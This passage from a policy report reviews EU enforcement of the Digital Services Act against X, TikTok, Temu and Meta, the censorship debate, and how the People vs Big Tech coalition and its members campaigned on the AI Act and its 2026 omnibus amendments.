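Later cases are much closer to the coalition's concerns. The Commission's preliminary findings are provisional and the company can reply to them, so they do not establish a breach.

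| Date | Company and step | Subject | Tests the duties on systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X: €120 million fine | Checkmarks, ad archive, data access | No |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok: preliminary findings | Infinite scroll and other addictive features | Yes |
| First half of 2026 | Temu: €200 million fine | Inadequate risk assessment | Yes, for a marketplace |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta: preliminary findings | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Yes |
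| 6 November 2026 | TikTok: preliminary findings | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Yes, including the ranking itself |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta: binding commitments | Reporting and complaints | No |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta: preliminary findings | Scam ads | Yes, for advertising |

Temu, an online marketplace, had relied on general information about e-commerce in its risk assessment. The Commission objected that Temu had not examined its own service, including whether its recommender system promoted illegal products. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K takes such cases as a sign that platforms can no longer judge their own compliance unchecked. In October the Commission accepted an action plan in which Temu promises to investigate whether its recommender system promoted illegal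 products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Illegal products are easier to identify, however, than harmful sequences of legal videos.

The November case against TikTok addresses that harder problem. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission writes that "the more a user interacts with a certain type of content," the more similar content the algorithm recommends, even if the subject is sadness or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that, according to officials, no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system before. The officials had analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They said TikTok's "not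 interested" button stops working after a while.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This closely resembles what the coalition proposed in March 2024, when it also complained about buttons that do not work as promised. The similarity does not prove influence, since many researchers had made the same criticisms. One official said that the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", whereas *Fixing Recommender Systems* had called for platforms to disclose their algorithms' technical details. Those details may be less important for proving harm than the campaigners thought.

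Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would write part of this approach into law by stopping platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The coalition had gone further, asking for a default feed without behavioural profiling for both children and adults.

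In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got the chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more and argues that the Act's rules on systemic risk should have helped to prevent the scandal. She asks what anyone can expect from regulators on more contested content if they cannot act effectively here.

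### A member's verdict, and the turn to market power

In February 2026, Szymielewicz complained that alternative feeds were hidden and little used. This was a statement by a member rather than by the coalition, and it was less positive than the coalition's list of achievements.

A Dutch case supports her complaint and shows that the law can partly address it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram presented the option of a feed without profiling. The court ordered Meta to change its interface, and Fabbri reports that Meta gave no technical justification for the old design and dropped its objections to that order on appeal. Courts can therefore make the option easier to find, but they cannot use Article 38 to make a platform build a good alternative or let a competitor supply one.

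This limit helps explain the coalition's growing interest in market power and its "Break Open Big Tech" priority. The letter to Breton had already called for a "marketplace" of third-party feeds. In 2025 the coalition joined search engines, browser makers and consumer groups in urging the Commission to enforce the Digital Markets Act against Google.

Opening a platform to rival feeds and breaking up the company that owns it are different remedies. If Meta had to sell Instagram, the new owner would still earn money from advertising and have a reason to keep people scrolling. A break-up might reduce Meta's political power and give users more choice of services, but it would not by itself change the scoring formula. The DSA provides for neither remedy, so their absence is not a failure of enforcement.

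### Is the DSA censorship?

The Commission did not publish its decision on X. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives, which regards the DSA as censorship, released it in January 2026. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. Brett Shumate, a senior official at the department, accused the Commission of trying to control American companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

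The censorship charge is strongest against the rules on systemic risk. They cover harm to public debate and elections, which lawful speech can cause. A platform that does too little about such harm risks a heavy fine but has no comparable reason to worry about doing too much, so it may quietly demote lawful posts that a regulator might dislike. It can do this without being ordered to, and the people who wrote the posts may never find out. The campaigners who signed the checklist asked for something similar when they called for platforms to "suppress the algorithmic reach" of disinformation, much of which is legal. In the TikTok case, officials deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules.

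The text of the DSA contains some protection. It leaves other EU and national laws to define which posts are illegal. Article 34 lists freedom of expression among the rights that platforms must not endanger, and Article 35 requires them to consider fundamental rights when they choose a remedy. Users can also challenge a decision to remove or demote their posts. It is uncertain how well these protections work against unseen pressure, and this is harder to judge because the Commission habitually keeps its decisions and evidence confidential.

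The coalition's best defence is that it mainly wants to change how feeds work, regardless of what people post. It calls free speech for all a critical right in the current summary of its Declaration. Turning off profiling by default fits this defence well because the rule treats all opinions alike, but demoting disinformation and favouring "credible" sources do not, because both require someone to judge the content.

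The censorship charge does not accurately describe the fine on X. Two of the three grounds require X to reveal more, and the third concerns a misleading label. The Commission did not penalise X for leaving a post online or order it to take one down. Shumate's argument about jurisdiction is also weak for X's Irish company, because it runs the service in the EU and is one of the addressees. His argument is stronger for the American parent companies and Elon Musk personally, whom the Commission included by borrowing a principle from competition law. The open investigation into information manipulation on X is a better test of the censorship charge, because there the Commission may have to decide what a platform should do about lawful political speech.

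## The AI Act: members' verdicts and the coalition's defence of the law, 2021–2026

People vs Big Tech seems never to have published its own assessment of the AI Act. Two web searches, one focused on its newsletter, found no coalition statement on the law, though they could have missed a remark in an old issue. Coalition members wrote about the Act, individually and in joint letters, usually to ask for stricter rules. The coalition's own name appears only on a joint letter from November 2025, which defended the law that some of those members had criticised.

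### Letters without the coalition's name

While Parliament was still forming its position, Ekō asked supporters to write to MEPs. Its appeal, *Send your message to MEPs*, called for a definition of AI that would cover systems posing significant risks to fundamental rights. Ekō's examples were the algorithms of Facebook and TikTok, so it was extending the coalition's main concern about the DSA to the AI Act.

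The big joint letters of 2023 mostly addressed other issues. In July, as the trilogues began, 150 organisations signed a statement listed on Amnesty's website as *A civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Their concerns were surveillance of public spaces, crime prediction, asylum, and automated decisions on welfare and jobs. Another letter that year opposed a new exemption in Article 6, and a third followed on 8 December, the day before the deal.

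People vs Big Tech signed none of the three, though some of its members did. It may have stayed out because a separate coalition led by EDRi was already campaigning on the AI Act, but this is a guess.

### Two demands for the last trilogues

The letter with the closest ties to the coalition came from Avaaz, about two weeks before the negotiators expected to finish. Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act* lists 12 signatories, including Ekō, Defend Democracy, Fair Vote UK and #jesuislà. All but the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also appear on a later list of signatories to the Declaration published by People vs Big Tech. People vs Big Tech itself did not sign the letter.

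The signatories wanted everyone who uses a listed high-risk system, public or private, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and they got about half of this. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It therefore applies to a city council that uses AI to decide on benefits and a bank that uses it to decide on loans, but not to a supermarket chain that uses it to screen job applicants or to the operator of a power grid.

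The assessment is also weaker than the one in the letter. The user must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and what happens if harm occurs, then send the results to the national authority. But Article 27 doesn't require the user to consult the people affected, which the signatories had wanted, or to abandon a system whose risks look serious.

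This makes one of Avaaz's examples doubtful. Amsterdam's police had put young people on a list of likely offenders, and Avaaz wrote that a compulsory assessment "would have" prevented the injustice. An assessment might have exposed the problem earlier, but the police could have described the risk accurately and kept using the list.

Avaaz argued that business would welcome the assessments, citing support from an investor group representing $1.66 trillion in assets and from 89% of the Spanish small and medium-sized firms it had polled that were developing or using AI. The letter doesn't state how many firms Avaaz polled or what it asked them. Investors don't complete the assessments themselves, so their support is weak evidence about the cost.

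The signatories' other demand was that negotiators not treat voluntary codes as sufficient for general-purpose AI models, and they mostly succeeded. Article 53 requires providers, the companies that develop these models, to document them, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and *Article 55* also requires them to report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties bind them whether or not they sign it.

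The code still matters because "assess and mitigate" is so vague. Official technical standards would normally supply the detail, and a provider that followed them would be legally presumed to comply. But by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline by its research service. It was pointing companies to the code of practice instead. The voluntary code is now the main guide to what the law requires, although the signatories did keep such codes from replacing the law.

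### Won and lost in 2024

Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that both sides complained about the December 2023 deal before its details were public. The EDRi-led coalition gave a fuller verdict in a joint analysis in April 2024, after Parliament had approved the final text. The coalition's gains included partial bans on some of the most dangerous uses, a public database of high-risk systems, and the impact assessments. Its losses mostly concerned the state, because the Act has exemptions for police and migration authorities and leaves out systems used only for national security.

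The database provision contains both a gain and a loss. Providers of most high-risk systems must publish their instructions for use, but the European Commission's text of *Annex VIII* exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. These systems can lead to arrest or deportation, and will be the hardest for outsiders to examine.

This verdict came from the EDRi-led coalition, which is separate from People vs Big Tech but shares members with it. While the Declaration called for government control of companies, the EDRi-led coalition also wanted the law to control governments.

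### The filter

The Commission's original draft treated every use on its list as high-risk. Lawmakers added the filter during the negotiations, and the 2023 letter on Article 6 called for the filter's removal.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a provider may use the filter if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, and is intended to do one of four things:

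- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever else it does. Suppose a city buys software for handling applications for housing benefit.

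| What the software does | Can the provider declare it not high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sorts scanned payslips and leases into folders | Probably, as a narrow procedural task |
| Corrects the grammar of a decision that a caseworker has written | Probably, as an improvement to finished work |
| Tells a supervisor when decisions depart from the office's usual pattern | Probably, if a person reviews them properly and the software does not profile the caseworkers |
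| Summarises each application for the caseworker | Open to argument: this is preparation, but a summary that omits a key fact could decide the case |
| Scores applicants on how likely they are to have understated their income | No, because it profiles them |

The profiling rule keeps many of the systems that campaigners fear most out of the exemption, since those systems are usually dangerous because they predict something about a person. The summary tool is a harder case, because if its provider declares it not high-risk, the provider avoids the duties on risk control and human oversight. The city also no longer has to carry out an impact assessment, since Article 27 covers only high-risk systems.

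Companies classify their own systems and the authorities may check later, which would be a fairer description than "self-regulation". Nobody has to approve the provider's decision before the software goes on sale, but the provider must write down its reasons, register the system in the EU database and show its reasons to a national authority on request. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 80*, the authority can reclassify the system and make the provider correct the breach or face a fine.

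The authorities can check a doubtful case only if they notice it. With thousands of products on the market, an official can't ask for the file on a system she has never heard of. The database is therefore an important part of the safeguard, because journalists and campaign groups can search it too.

The European Commission could narrow the filter further through its guidelines, which the Act required it to publish by 2 February 2026. It missed that date, and the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft open for comment that July. The law firm Freshfields reports that the draft exempts parts of a larger system only if they are "genuinely separable", do procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Under the draft, a company could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a benefits-scoring system into five harmless-looking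 modules.

### Industry's case, and the evidence on lobbying

In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Renault, warned in an open letter that Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness. They objected especially to heavy rules for general-purpose models regardless of their use. This is a reasonable objection to a law that is supposed to regulate by risk, because the same model can draft a birthday card and a medical report. Avaaz answered that such models are like concrete and bricks, because a builder who uses them has to know that they are safe. Both arguments have some force, and the Act reflects both in its two tiers of duties for these models.

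The companies' later complaint about timing was stronger. Providers were supposed to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2026 with the help of technical standards. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. Without standards, a small firm would have had to work out for itself what counted as sufficient accuracy or human oversight, or pay lawyers for their best judgement.

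Campaigners blamed lobbying for much of what they disliked. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* accused the large companies of working behind closed doors to leave the most advanced systems unregulated. Articles 53 and 55 regulate those systems, so if that was the companies' aim, they failed. It is more plausible that lobbying weakened the rules.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reported that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. In Parliament, corporate interests accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI that year, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later found a similar imbalance in the drafting of the 2025 code of practice, where model developers had their own workshops with the drafters and other participants had much less access.

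Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral, because it belongs to People vs Big Tech and signed the Avaaz letter. Its counts are useful, but they measure access, and companies may ask for more meetings simply because they have more staff. Separate workshops are also easier to defend when only model makers will have to follow the code. Showing influence would require tracing particular changes in the drafts to particular companies' requests.

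### The coalition signs a letter

People vs Big Tech signed a letter against the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission was preparing in November 2025. Amnesty International published the letter as *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, with 127 signatories. EDRi's later version, under the same title, has 133, with additions such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The coalition is on both lists.

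The signatories called the plans potentially "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Most of the letter concerns privacy law, but they also warned that the omnibus would remove some of the AI Act's safeguards and delay others, including penalties for selling dangerous systems. Their most specific claim was that the filter would let providers exempt themselves "unilaterally and secretly" from all obligations, without the public or the authorities knowing.

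The signatories wrote before the Commission had published its proposal, but they were correctly informed about registration. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November, would have abolished the duty to register systems that used the filter. The rest of the claim was exaggerated. The Act already let providers exempt their systems unilaterally, so only the secrecy was new. Providers would still have had to document their reasons and show them to authorities that asked, and the Act's bans would still have applied. But without registration, authorities would have found it much harder to know which providers to ask, so the signatories were right about the main danger.

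Seven of the 12 organisations behind the Avaaz letter also signed this one, including Ekō, AI Forensics and Corporate Europe Observatory. They were now defending a law that had given them only part of what they wanted. The tone had changed. The signatories described EU technology law as "the best defence we have" and did not mention the police and migration exemptions that the EDRi-led coalition had criticised 19 months earlier.

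The coalition's signature therefore shows that it opposed weakening the AI Act, but not whether it thought the original Act was good enough.

### What changed in 2026

Parliament approved the AI part of the omnibus on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

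| The letter's warning | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| Providers could exempt their systems in secret | Keeps compulsory registration, but with less information |
| Key parts would be delayed | Moves the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Penalties for dangerous systems would come later | Has this effect for high-risk systems, because nobody can breach a duty that does not yet apply |
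| Safeguards would disappear | Weakens some, such as the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and leaves most of the high-risk requirements in place |

The most serious warning did not come true. The final text calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Lawmakers removed only two items from the entry, a short summary of why the provider thinks the system is not high-risk and the countries where it is available. Both appear in an earlier text published as Statewatch's *Annex II*. In the housing benefit example, a journalist could still find the summarising software and see that its provider calls it preparatory, but not the provider's reasons or whether any city in her country could buy it.

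That is a loss, but a much smaller one than the Commission had proposed. The letter may have helped save the register, though the outcome alone cannot show this. Nobody yet knows how often companies will use the filter, because Article 6 now applies only from December 2027.

The delay happened as warned, and its effects will last beyond the new dates. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A provider that in November 2027 launches a tool for ranking job applicants can keep selling the same model after the duties begin without meeting them. This exception was in the original Act, but the postponement extends it to products launched during the additional 16 months. Frequent software updates may bring many of these products under the rules, depending on what counts as a significant change.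 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Impact assessments are still required, but a council can now copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into them or refer to those parts. This saves work but could encourage officials to treat discrimination or access to benefits as a privacy question. The Commission also lost its power to give a code of practice general legal validity across the EU, and must instead publish an assessment of whether each code is adequate.

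The omnibus made the law stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image tools if such results are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. It directly addresses the Grok scandal. The letter had asked the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act. If the Commission had agreed, lawmakers could not have used the omnibus to add the ban.

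In another change relevant to the coalition's main subject, the AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, using the platforms' DSA risk assessments as its starting point. A weak DSA assessment of a recommender system could therefore also weaken supervision under the AI Act.

Critics who consider the Act too strict were also disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels has only gained time. How useful that time will be depends largely on the standards bodies. They published their first standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, and the European Parliament reports that the rest are still in development.
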